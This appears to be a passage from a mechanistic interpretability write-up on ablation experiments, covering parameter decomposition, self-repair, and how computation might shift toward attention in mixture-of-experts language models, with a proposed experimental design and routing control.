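Heads and neurons may not be the right units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the weights of a four-layer language model into small learned parts, many of which spanned several heads. They trained the parts so that ablating any supposedly unneeded ones would preserve the model's output, even when an adversary chose which to ablate.

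### From one layer to large mixtures of experts

These experiments show what can go wrong with ablation in a deep network. None of the language models tested uses experts, so the experiments don't show whether the shift towards attention on add-7 also occurs in large MoE models.

The one-layer results support conflicting predictions about current MoE models. These models use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token than the add-7 models do, which might shift more computation into attention. But their designers usually hold computation per token roughly constant, and most of the gap on add-7 disappeared under that condition.

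A direct test would be to train pairs of deep models, one with experts and one without, on the same text and with the same attention layers, from several random seeds. The experimenter would remove one FFN at a time and measure the margin twice, first with later components frozen and then with them free to respond. If experts move computation into attention, the MoE should keep more of its margin in the frozen runs, and direct logit attribution should trace the difference to attention. A difference that appeared only in the free runs would suggest self-repair.

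MoE models need another control, because removing an early FFN can change which experts later routers select. This rerouting can add to the damage or help repair it. Repeating the free run with every token sent to the experts it used in the intact model would isolate the effect of the rerouting.
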